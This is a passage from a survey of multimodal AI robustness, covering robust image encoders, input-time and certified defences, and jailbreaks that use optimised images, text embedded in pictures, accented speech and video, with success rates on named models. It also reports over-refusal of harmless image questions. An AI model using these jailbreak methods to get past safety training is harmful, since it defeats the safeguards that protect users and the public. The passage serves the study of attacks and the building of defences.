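Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and its output on the clean image $x$, $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$, is the target. The new encoder $\phi$ starts as a copy of the original. Projected gradient descent searches the altered images $z$ within the budget for the one whose embedding under $\phi$ is farthest from the target, and training then adjusts $\phi$ to bring that embedding closer. The formula uses Euclidean distance, so a change in the embedding's length counts as an error, as does a change in its direction.

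The maximum covers every image within the budget, including $x$ itself, so the new encoder's error on the clean image can never exceed the loss. If the loss is small, the new encoder does almost the same as the old one on clean images, so a developer can replace the CLIP encoder in a finished model without retraining the projector or the language model.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an image's similarity to captions stays nearly the same if training changes its embedding only slightly. For any caption, the cosine similarity changes by at most $2/\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$ times the distance between the image's old and new embeddings. If the original embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no caption's similarity changes by more than 0.1.

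The fixed target also limits how robust the new encoder can become. Suppose two clean images are so alike that a single altered image $z$ lies within the budget of both, and that CLIP's original embeddings of the two are a distance $d$ apart. The new encoder gives $z$ only one embedding, which must lie at least $d/2$ from one of the two targets, however long it is trained. Photographs are rarely that similar, so we can't tell from this argument how low the limit is. But FARE's two aims do conflict, because the new encoder is trained to barely react to small changes and also to reproduce, on clean images, the output of CLIP's original encoder, which reacts strongly to them.

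Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. To measure the result in a model that writes text, Schlarmann and colleagues used CIDEr, which scores a caption by the words and short phrases it shares with several captions written by people. Phrases that are rare across the collection count for more, so "fire hydrant" adds more to the score than "a man". CIDEr is not a percentage, and good captions can score above 100.

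On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, LLaVA with the original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images and 3.1 under a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. With TeCoA the scores were 88.3 and 35.3, and with FARE they were 102.4 and 40.9. Training FARE at 2/255 instead raised the clean score to 109.9 but lowered the score under attack to 31.0.

FARE looked much stronger against attackers who wanted one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried each of six target texts, including a phishing link and advice to sell stocks, on 25 images. LLaVA produced the attacker's text all 150 times with CLIP and never with FARE. This is compatible with the caption results, because forcing an exact sentence takes far more control than spoiling a caption. The researchers concluded that such hidden attacks are "no longer possible" once FARE replaces CLIP. That conclusion holds at 4/255 at most, since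 targeted attacks on FARE largely succeeded again in a later test at 8/255, described below.

Attackers without access to the new encoder, FARE, had little success. Images computed against OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder cut LLaVA's score to 25.5 when LLaVA also used CLIP, but LLaVA with FARE still scored 108.8 on the same images. Replacing a well-known public encoder with a private robust one therefore also denies attackers their best surrogate for computing such images.

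### A robust text encoder

CLIP's text encoder can be just as fragile. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's objective to it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i, S_i') \le k} \|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i')\|_2^2$$

The budget is now the Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn sentence $S_i$ into $S_i'$. Because text is discrete, LEAF searches for harmful edits by trial and error. It puts a space at 50 random positions in a sentence, keeps the position that does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the encoders LEAF trains are nearly as robust as those trained with the earlier attack.

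LEAF raised CLIP's accuracy at sorting news items from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character was changed. Training on random typos alone gave about half that gain. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also had to forbid changes that create a new English word, since these can change what the sentence means. Without that rule, accuracy at classifying clean ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% before the text encoder was trained to 65.5% afterwards.

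LEAF matters mainly for image search and text-to-image generators. It matters less for assistants like LLaVA, which use only CLIP's image encoder and pass the user's words straight to the language model.

### Predicting which encoders will transfer

FARE and Sim-CLIP (2024) are among several methods that keep the new encoder's output close to the original CLIP's. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this restriction keeps robustness low. They dropped it and trained LLaVA to use encoders that other researchers had already made robust.

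Training a multimodal model is expensive, so they first looked for a cheap way to rule out unsuitable encoders. Their alignment test learns a single matrix $W$ that translates the robust encoder's output $\phi_r(x)$ into CLIP's embedding $\phi_c(x)$:

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over a batch of $B$ images, and the robust encoder does not change. The translated embeddings then go through ordinary CLIP classification while a ten-step attack alters the images with a budget of 1/255. A matrix can only rotate, stretch and mix features, so if accuracy under attack is high, the encoder must already contain robust features that correspond to what captions describe.

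Two encoders from the AdvXL family did best. Their developers had trained them adversarially, first on web-scale images with captions, as in CLIP, and then on ImageNet's labels. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. Malik and colleagues then built LLaVA models around both AdvXL encoders and one of the weaker ones, ViT-B/16, and these models ranked in the order the test had predicted. Three encoders are a small sample, though, and the published test results don't include AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder they eventually preferred, which was adversarially trained only on captioned images.

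### Clean and attacked scores

The table gives LLaVA's average scores with each encoder on two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four datasets of questions about images (accuracy). The attack has a budget of 8/255 and full access to the model. It is run with several correct answers as starting points, then repeated at higher numerical precision on the images that survive. In the last two rows, LLaVA itself is also adversarially trained.

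| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
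| Original CLIP, LLaVA trained on attacks | 54.8 | below 1 | 36.6% | below 1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE and was 11.7 points more accurate. It also did better on clean images. The attack still more than halved its captioning score. Much of the remaining loss on clean images is in reading text, which would affect an assistant that processes scanned invoices. On questions about text in pictures, accuracy was 42.9% with the original CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

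The comparison can't show whether the gain comes from dropping the restriction to CLIP's output. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and design as FARE's encoder, but it was also adversarially trained on vastly more images, and either difference could explain the result. Malik and colleagues also conclude that captions matter more than scale. Their example of an encoder trained without captions, ViT-B/16, is a smaller network trained on far less data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scale alone. The comparison within the AdvXL family is better evidence, because AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, which were trained further on ImageNet's labels, were less robust in LLaVA than the smaller encoder whose training stopped after the captions.

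Running a robust encoder alongside the original improves performance on clean images but sacrifices most of the robustness, because an attacker only needs to fool the weaker encoder. In a separate comparison on captioning and reading tasks, AdvXL-G alone averaged 66.6 on clean images and 43.5 under a simpler attack at 8/255. Adding CLIP raised the clean score to 85.5 but cut the score under attack to 8.0.

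### Training the whole model on attacks

In the last two rows of the table, each training step attacks the complete model, from pixels to answer, and then adjusts the projector and the language model to give the right answer despite the attack. Malik and colleagues did this only during instruction tuning, the stage at which LLaVA learns to follow requests, with three-step attacks at 4/255.

With the original CLIP encoder, the defence made the model worse. The captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Scores under the strong attack were already close to zero and could barely fall further, but under a simpler attack at 4/255, the captioning score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and accuracy on questions from 14.0% to 8.4%.

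A likely reason is that the CLIP encoder stayed frozen in these runs. When an attack scrambles the encoder's output, the later parts of the model receive vectors that no longer describe the picture, and adjusting those parts cannot recover the lost information. They can learn to rely less on the picture, but this worsens performance on clean images too. Malik and colleagues conclude that this kind of training requires a robust encoder. The results support that conclusion for a frozen encoder, but don't show whether training CLIP's encoder along with the rest would have made it robust.

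When started from AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised captioning scores by 1.9 CIDEr points and question-answering accuracy by 4.3 points under the strong attack, but lowered them by 4.0 and 2.4 points on clean images. Accuracy under attack rose on all four question collections, so that gain looks real. The captioning gain is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it. Updating the robust encoder as well lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because instruction tuning uses far less data than the encoder's original training and overwrote some of what it had learned.

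Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, had already combined adversarial training from scratch on web-scale data with adversarial instruction tuning. They report robustness improvements of about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering over earlier defences. Two groups have now found that the combination works, though both built on LLaVA, which is small and old compared with current commercial models.

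Malik and colleagues also ran the targeted-attack test mentioned above, using 25 images and three target texts. At 8/255, the attacks largely succeeded against LLaVA with FARE, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed them.

### Jailbreak images and bad weather

An encoder trained to resist one kind of attack might also resist others. Malik and colleagues tested this on encoders that had not been trained against jailbreaks. They paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and counted the answers that an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

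| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L gave at most about half as many toxic answers as the undefended model, even at perturbation budgets that visibly damage the image. FARE no longer protected the model at a budget of 128/255.

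The counts probably understate the danger. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so the worst possible image is at least as harmful. Yet the count for the original CLIP fell when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255, so the attack evidently missed images more harmful than those it found.

A robust encoder also can't stop a language model from complying with harmful requests when the image is unaltered. In a smaller test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with CLIP complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the image was unaltered and 24 under an attack at 16/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15. FARE therefore removed most of the attack's effect but didn't reduce compliance when the image was unaltered.

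Encoders trained to resist attacks can do worse than the original CLIP on ordinary image damage. Malik and colleagues measured how much COCO captioning scores fell between the mildest and the most severe of five levels of damage. In fog, the score fell by 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. With fading contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP and by about 94% with either robust encoder. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore faint differences in brightness, and fog makes all differences faint. Scores fell less with the robust encoders under JPEG compression, and slightly less with AdvXLCLIP-L under some kinds of noise. In a car's camera, a robust encoder could protect against rare attacks but perform worse in fog, which is more common.

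### Defences applied when the image arrives

Some defences process each image a user submits, without changing the model. They are easy to add, but each depends on something the attacker doesn't know or doesn't account for. Attackers have defeated many earlier defences by accounting for it.

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the image, which disrupts the precise pattern of tiny changes that an attack depends on. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the scores of LLaVA with the original CLIP on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial training, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could improve it only slightly.

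In the basic test, the attacker had the model's weights but did not know that the user would add noise. Malik and colleagues then let the attacker prepare for the noise by averaging the loss over many noisy copies of the image, and the defence still helped substantially. An attacker who knows the method still does not know which random values the system will draw. But Malik and colleagues say that the protection does not extend to fully adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers with limited knowledge. Warning the model in the prompt that the image might be altered barely helped.

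MirrorCheck looks for a mismatch between the picture and the model's description of it. A text-to-image generator draws a new picture from the description, and an encoder compares it with the one the user sent. If an altered photograph of water birds makes the model describe a rusty metal object, the generator draws a rusty object, and the low similarity exposes the attack. The method assumes that the attacker has not also optimised the image against the encoder. It also works better for large errors than for small ones, because two pictures of an invoice look much the same whether the amount is 900 or 9,000. Multi-Shield, a related defence for classifiers, withholds an answer when the picture does not match the text for the predicted label.

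ATAC corrects the embedding instead of the picture. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, start from the observation that flipping or rotating an image weakens an attack on it. Their method works as follows:

1. Make five versions of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction.
2. Compute how far, and in which direction, each version's embedding $f(x_i)$ lies from the embedding $f(x)$ of the image as submitted.
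3. Average these five differences, and check whether they point the same way. In a clean image they scatter, while in an attacked one they tend to agree.
4. If their average cosine similarity to the mean difference exceeds 0.85, move the embedding seven times the mean difference. Otherwise leave it alone.

With $\bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i (f(x_i) - f(x))$, the corrected embedding is $f(x) + 7\bar d$. (Su and Balogh's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the embedding further from the flipped and rotated versions. Their explanation requires the order given here.)

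The results look too good, because CLIP with ATAC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Over 13 image collections, it classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly but only about 60% of clean ones. In one collection, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, accuracy rose from 16% on clean images to 66% on attacked ones, even though an attack cannot add geographical evidence to a photograph.

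Su and Balogh attribute this to a flaw in untargeted attacks that ATAC can exploit. The flaw probably arises because the attacker uses the correct label to compute a change that moves the embedding away from it, so the direction of the change reveals the label. A large step in the opposite direction then produces the right answer more reliably than the clean image would. An attack aimed at a particular wrong answer reveals much less. Su and Balogh report that ATAC still beats earlier defences when they limit or remove the flaw, and that some robustness remains against adaptive attacks. These results, not the 80.9%, indicate how much protection ATAC offers. The tests cover only classification with CLIP, not models that write text.

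### Guarantees and free text

Certified robustness replaces tests against particular attacks with a proof that no change within a given size can alter the answer.

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to get such a proof for a large network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label comes up with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

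$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The proof works because a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The two clouds overlap so much that the share of votes can't change by more than a known amount. Nothing about the network's design enters into it, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

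The guaranteed radius is small, though. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. An attack that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than 0.5/255.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The system has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, and to be 99.9% sure that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. That may be acceptable for a classifier, but a large multimodal model would have to generate 688 complete answers to one question.

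Free text causes a more basic problem, because the proof counts votes for identical outputs. Given 688 noisy copies of a photograph, a model might write "a dog on a sofa", "a brown dog lying on a couch" and hundreds of other correct captions. No caption would come near a majority, so there would be nothing to certify. Certifying one word at a time doesn't help much, since each word depends on the words before it and a harmless early difference can change the rest of the caption.

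A developer can reduce the answers to a few categories before counting, such as yes or no, harmful or harmless, or one of a robot's permitted commands. The theorem then applies again, but only to the category. An attacker could still change the dog into a cat in an answer that is certified to stay "harmless". Grouping captions by meaning would come closer to what users want, but requires deciding which captions mean the same thing. If the developer uses another language model for this, the certificate guarantees only that the model's classification stays the same, and that classification may be wrong.

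Another option is to certify only the encoder, by proving that a small change to the image can shift the encoder's averaged output only a limited distance. This avoids the problem of counting captions. But the projector and the language model then process that output, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the answer unless there is also a bound on how much a small shift affects them.

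## Images, audio and video that weaken refusals

Most of the defences above are designed for altered images that still look like the original. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot is usually the user, and nobody else sees the image, so it doesn't need to look like an original. It can be pure noise, a page of text or an ordinary photograph, as long as the model complies with a request it would refuse if typed.

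### Why refusals fail

Developers mostly use written conversations to teach models to refuse. They build many open multimodal models by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that has already had this training. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, used the language model Vicuna without changing its weights. Vicuna had learned to refuse certain typed requests, but a picture of the same words reaches it as different vectors. A model may extract the request from those vectors and carry it out, because they are too unlike its training examples to trigger a refusal.

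Images and sound are also easier to optimise than text, so an attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to search for an image or sound that makes the model give a harmful answer. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but it gives no assurance about the strange inputs that such a search finds.

Sometimes text and an image are harmless separately but harmful together. The question "How many of these can I take at once?" is ordinary next to a photograph of vitamin tablets but alarming next to one of sleeping pills. An attacker can split a harmful request between text and an image, and a filter that checks them separately will pass both.

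These causes need different remedies. Safety training on images of written requests should help with rendered text, but attackers can still use the model's gradients to craft adversarial inputs. Catching a harmful request that has been split into parts requires judging the parts together.

### Optimised images in 2023

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best text-based attacks of the time succeeded against Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. Images optimised against MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and a third open model made all three produce the chosen toxic text every time.

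The text attacks had little success against Vicuna, but they were evidently too weak to measure its robustness. Carlini and colleagues tested them on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using cases where brute-force search had already found a working text. The better attack found a solution in 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The researchers conjectured that a stronger attack would succeed. Later that year an attack called GCG did, and text computed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

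The definition of success was loose, since an output counted as toxic if it contained a chosen word. In one of the text attacks, Vicuna swore and then explained that it was joking. The 100% success rate for images therefore shows that the attacks can control a model's words, but not that they can get it to give useful help with something harmful.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They optimised a single image to make MiniGPT-4 likely to write a small set of hateful sentences, then gave the model that image with 40 harmful instructions. The table gives the share of answers that human readers judged to contain the harmful content requested.

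| Type of request | Ordinary image | Altered image, 16/255 | Altered image, no limit | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The hateful sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, yet compliance with requests for both also rose, so the image had weakened refusals in general. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime without any attack.

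The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still did worse. Qi and colleagues point to the size of the two search spaces. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible versions, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow $10^{128}$ combinations. Both spaces are far too large to search by trial and error, so size alone can't explain the difference. The gradient makes the larger space easier to search. Qi and colleagues add that better text methods might narrow the gap.

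### Images that worked on only one model

An optimised image is a much smaller threat if it works only on a model whose weights the attacker has. Qi and colleagues found that such images also work on other models to some extent. Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic text continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model. On LLaVA, which uses a different language model, the share rose from 9.2% to 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for an image optimised on LLaVA itself. These figures are for the most effective of several images for each pair of models, and they measure toxic wording rather than compliance with harmful requests.

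In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to test whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also work on others. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against, and safety training did not noticeably slow the optimisation. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the original. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

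Images that weakened one model's refusals transferred only to near-copies of that model. The researchers gave some models with identical starting weights training on additional data. An image computed on the original model raised the harmfulness scores of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the original. Extra training on the same data also gradually reduced the effect. Changing the training procedure from one stage to two removed it completely, although the components and starting weights were the same. Images computed on eight close relatives of a target model transferred to it almost perfectly, except when the target was the two-stage model.

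Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transfer is impossible. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) has since reported transfer rates of up to 64.18% among MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, though two of the three share a language model.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest why image attacks fail to transfer between models when GCG's text attacks succeeded. They propose that attacks on input data can transfer because models trained on similar data respond to it similarly, while attacks on a model's internal representations usually can't because each model arranges them differently.

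They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

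Now suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the representation instead. The output of the first network shifts by $w \cdot \delta$. The output of the second shifts by

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The same $\delta$ generally has a different effect, because the second network reads it along different axes. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack of its length on the first network, the damage to the second as a fraction of the damage to the first is

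$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{H}$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. Half the time $R$ is negative and the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, which for 4,096 dimensions comes to 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance of even 10% transfer at less than three in a billion.

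Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that changed the internal layers mostly did not. In language models, they optimised vectors that replace word embeddings. These vectors jailbroke the model under attack but rarely any other, although results varied widely from run to run.

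The same vectors did transfer among a Llama model and 12 checkpoints from its further training. The average cosine similarity between two of these models' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, which compares the overall structure of two sets of representations, exceeded 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independently developed ones. A high value on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee transfer.

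Gupta and colleagues argue that in multimodal models, text is the data and an image acts like a disturbance of the model's internal state. They compared how models represent the same pictures after the projector and found no two models with similar representations. When they bypassed the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks transferred between models. This suggests that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring. The method is of little use to an ordinary attacker, who can upload a picture but can't insert vectors after the projector.

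### Why misperception transfers anyway

One result from the previous sections is hard to reconcile with this theory. The images that Zhao and colleagues computed on open encoders made closed models describe the wrong scene in most cases. If images in general behaved like attacks on internal representations, these should have failed too. Gupta and colleagues did not test these images.

Their proof also leaves the question open, because pixels are input data too, and two multimodal models that computed the same function would be fooled by exactly the same images. Treating images as internal disturbances is an analogy, and measurements taken after the projector support it for the models studied. Those models all attach a separate encoder to a language model, and models that process images and text together from the first layer may behave differently.

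The two findings are consistent if transfer depends on the image's intended effect. Every developer trains the projector to convey the content of the picture to the language model. If altered pixels carry features of rusty metal, each model's projector turns them into that model's own vectors for rusty metal. No visual feature means "comply with the next request", so an image optimised for compliance has to push one particular language model into an unusual internal state, and a different projector maps the same pixels to different vectors.

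This is an inference, but researchers could easily test it by optimising images for both goals on the same open models and comparing how often each kind works on the same closed models. If it is right, legible text in a picture should also transfer well, because every capable model can read text.

### PHANTOM and current models

The dataset *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, June 2026) supports that prediction. The researchers collected 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and used five published attacks to turn them into 47,524 pairs of images and prompts, generated against six open models. They then tested nine open models and six closed ones on a fixed set of 1,100 pairs per attack.

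Of the five attacks, BAP alters the picture and the prompt together, IDEATOR works over several turns of conversation, and MML, FC Attack and CSDJ put harmful text inside the picture. The table gives average success rates on the closed models and, for comparison, on Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 30% | 76% | 61% | 79% |
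| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 38% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 9% | 56% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 33% | 3% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 26% | 15% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 53% | 43% | 37% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 22% | 27% | 96% | 19% | 51% |

MML was the most widely effective attack, with success rates between 74% and 99% on the nine open models. It succeeded only 2.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, but CSDJ succeeded against the same two models 74.8% and 78.5% of the time. A developer who tested Opus 4.7 only against MML would have concluded that it was nearly immune to text hidden in pictures.

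Across the three Claude versions, better resistance to one attack did not mean better resistance overall. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MML's success rate fell by 53 percentage points, while BAP's rose by 36 and IDEATOR's by 24. The average success rate across the five attacks was 44%, 43% and 45% for the three versions. For an attacker who chooses whichever attack works best, the rates were 78%, 75% and 78%.

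The MML attack's success rate against Gemini varied sharply by subject. It was about 1% to 4% in four categories, including privacy and physical harm, but 93% or more for intellectual property and for medical, legal and financial advice. A filter or extra training aimed at certain subjects could explain this pattern, but outsiders can't see Google's safeguards. Also, a detailed answer in the advice category may do no harm.

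These rates depend heavily on the automated judge, and nobody checked its ratings by hand. Gallivanone and colleagues note that recent models rarely comply outright and more often include some harmful material in a long, cautious answer, which the judge may count as a successful attack. They also counted empty responses as refusals. The Claude models returned many empty responses and the GPT models very few, so part of the difference between the two families may come from filters around the models.

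### Speech, accents and video

Attackers can exploit speech in all the ways they can exploit images. A waveform is continuous, so an attacker can use gradients to search for audio that weakens refusals. Safety training in one spoken language also may not carry over to another language or accent. There is still little research on attacks through speech.

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested audio models with harmful requests spoken in several languages and accents, with and without effects such as echo. The largest increase in attack success was 57 percentage points, on one model, when reverberation was added to Kenyan-accented speech. Attacks in multilingual audio succeeded about three times as often as attacks in text. Unlike optimising a waveform, using an accent requires no technical skill or access to the model.

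Unfamiliar speech doesn't always help the attacker, because a model has to understand a request before it can comply. *PHANTOM* shows this for written prompts. Gallivanone and colleagues translated the text that accompanied the images and tested it on the nine open models. Turkish raised the attack success rate on Gemma 4 from 46% to 58%, and on one Qwen model from 54% to 69%. Farsi lowered it on DeepSeek-VL2 from 60% to 10%. A mixture of Turkish, Farsi and Khmer lowered it on eight of the nine models, often because the model lost track of the request and gave an irrelevant answer. A model that looks safe in a language may just be bad at it, and attacks on it could succeed more often as its language skills improve.

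In video, the harmful part of a request can be spread over time, so no single frame reveals it. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,264 pairs of synthetic videos and questions. Some questions are openly harmful, while others look innocent and become harmful only when combined with the video. Attacks using the innocent-looking questions succeeded 67.2% of the time on average. A text filter can't detect the harm from these questions alone, and a filter that samples a few frames may miss the harmful part of the video.

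### Safety training across inputs

The robust encoders described earlier reduce toxic output caused by altered pixels, but they don't protect against harmful requests written legibly in the picture. Protecting against those requires training the model to assess the picture and the text together.

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains for this directly. It builds on group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same input and learns from the differences between them. If answer $i$ out of $G$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

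$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With four answers and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

SafeGRPO trains a model with rewards set by fixed rules. The model first assesses the image, the text and their combination separately. It is rewarded when its verdicts match the labels in a training set of about 3,000 examples, and when its answer fits the verdict. In the example of the pills, the model would have to label the picture and the question harmless but the combination unsafe. Rong and colleagues report better safety on several benchmarks without a loss of general ability.

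This addresses split requests, and probably rendered text as well. Optimised images are harder to defend against, because an attacker with the weights can use gradients to optimise an image so that the model writes "safe" in its safety assessment. There is no particular reason to expect that training on ordinary unsafe pairs would prevent this.

### Filters and wrongful refusals

Some defences process the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then redraws it with an image generator. On MiniGPT-4, with images altered by up to 16/255, the share of toxic continuations fell from 53.6% to 37.5% at the best of three noise levels, close to the 34.8% for an ordinary image. At the other two levels it stayed near 50%. They did not test attacks designed to withstand the redrawing, and text in an image may well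 remain readable after it.

Output classifiers have an advantage here because a harmful answer is the same text whether the request was typed, drawn as a flowchart or spoken in a recording. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) filters both the input and the output of a text model. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation. These figures are for text. An input filter for a multimodal model would also have to understand pictures and speech about as well as the model it protects.

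Even a filter with a low error rate can block mostly harmless requests, because few requests are harmful. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the filter is less accurate for some accents or languages, it wrongly blocks their speakers more often.

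A model can also refuse a harmless question because of something in the image, such as a kitchen knife in a photograph of someone cooking. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 multimodal models on *MOSSBench*, a set of 300 harmless questions about images. The worst model refused 76%, and models that were safer on harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. *PHANTOM* doesn't measure this problem. It contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

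## Instructions planted in images, web pages and screens

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model, a prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else. The attacker puts an instruction into a picture, a web page or a recording, and the model carries it out as if the user had asked for it.

### From reading a label to following an order

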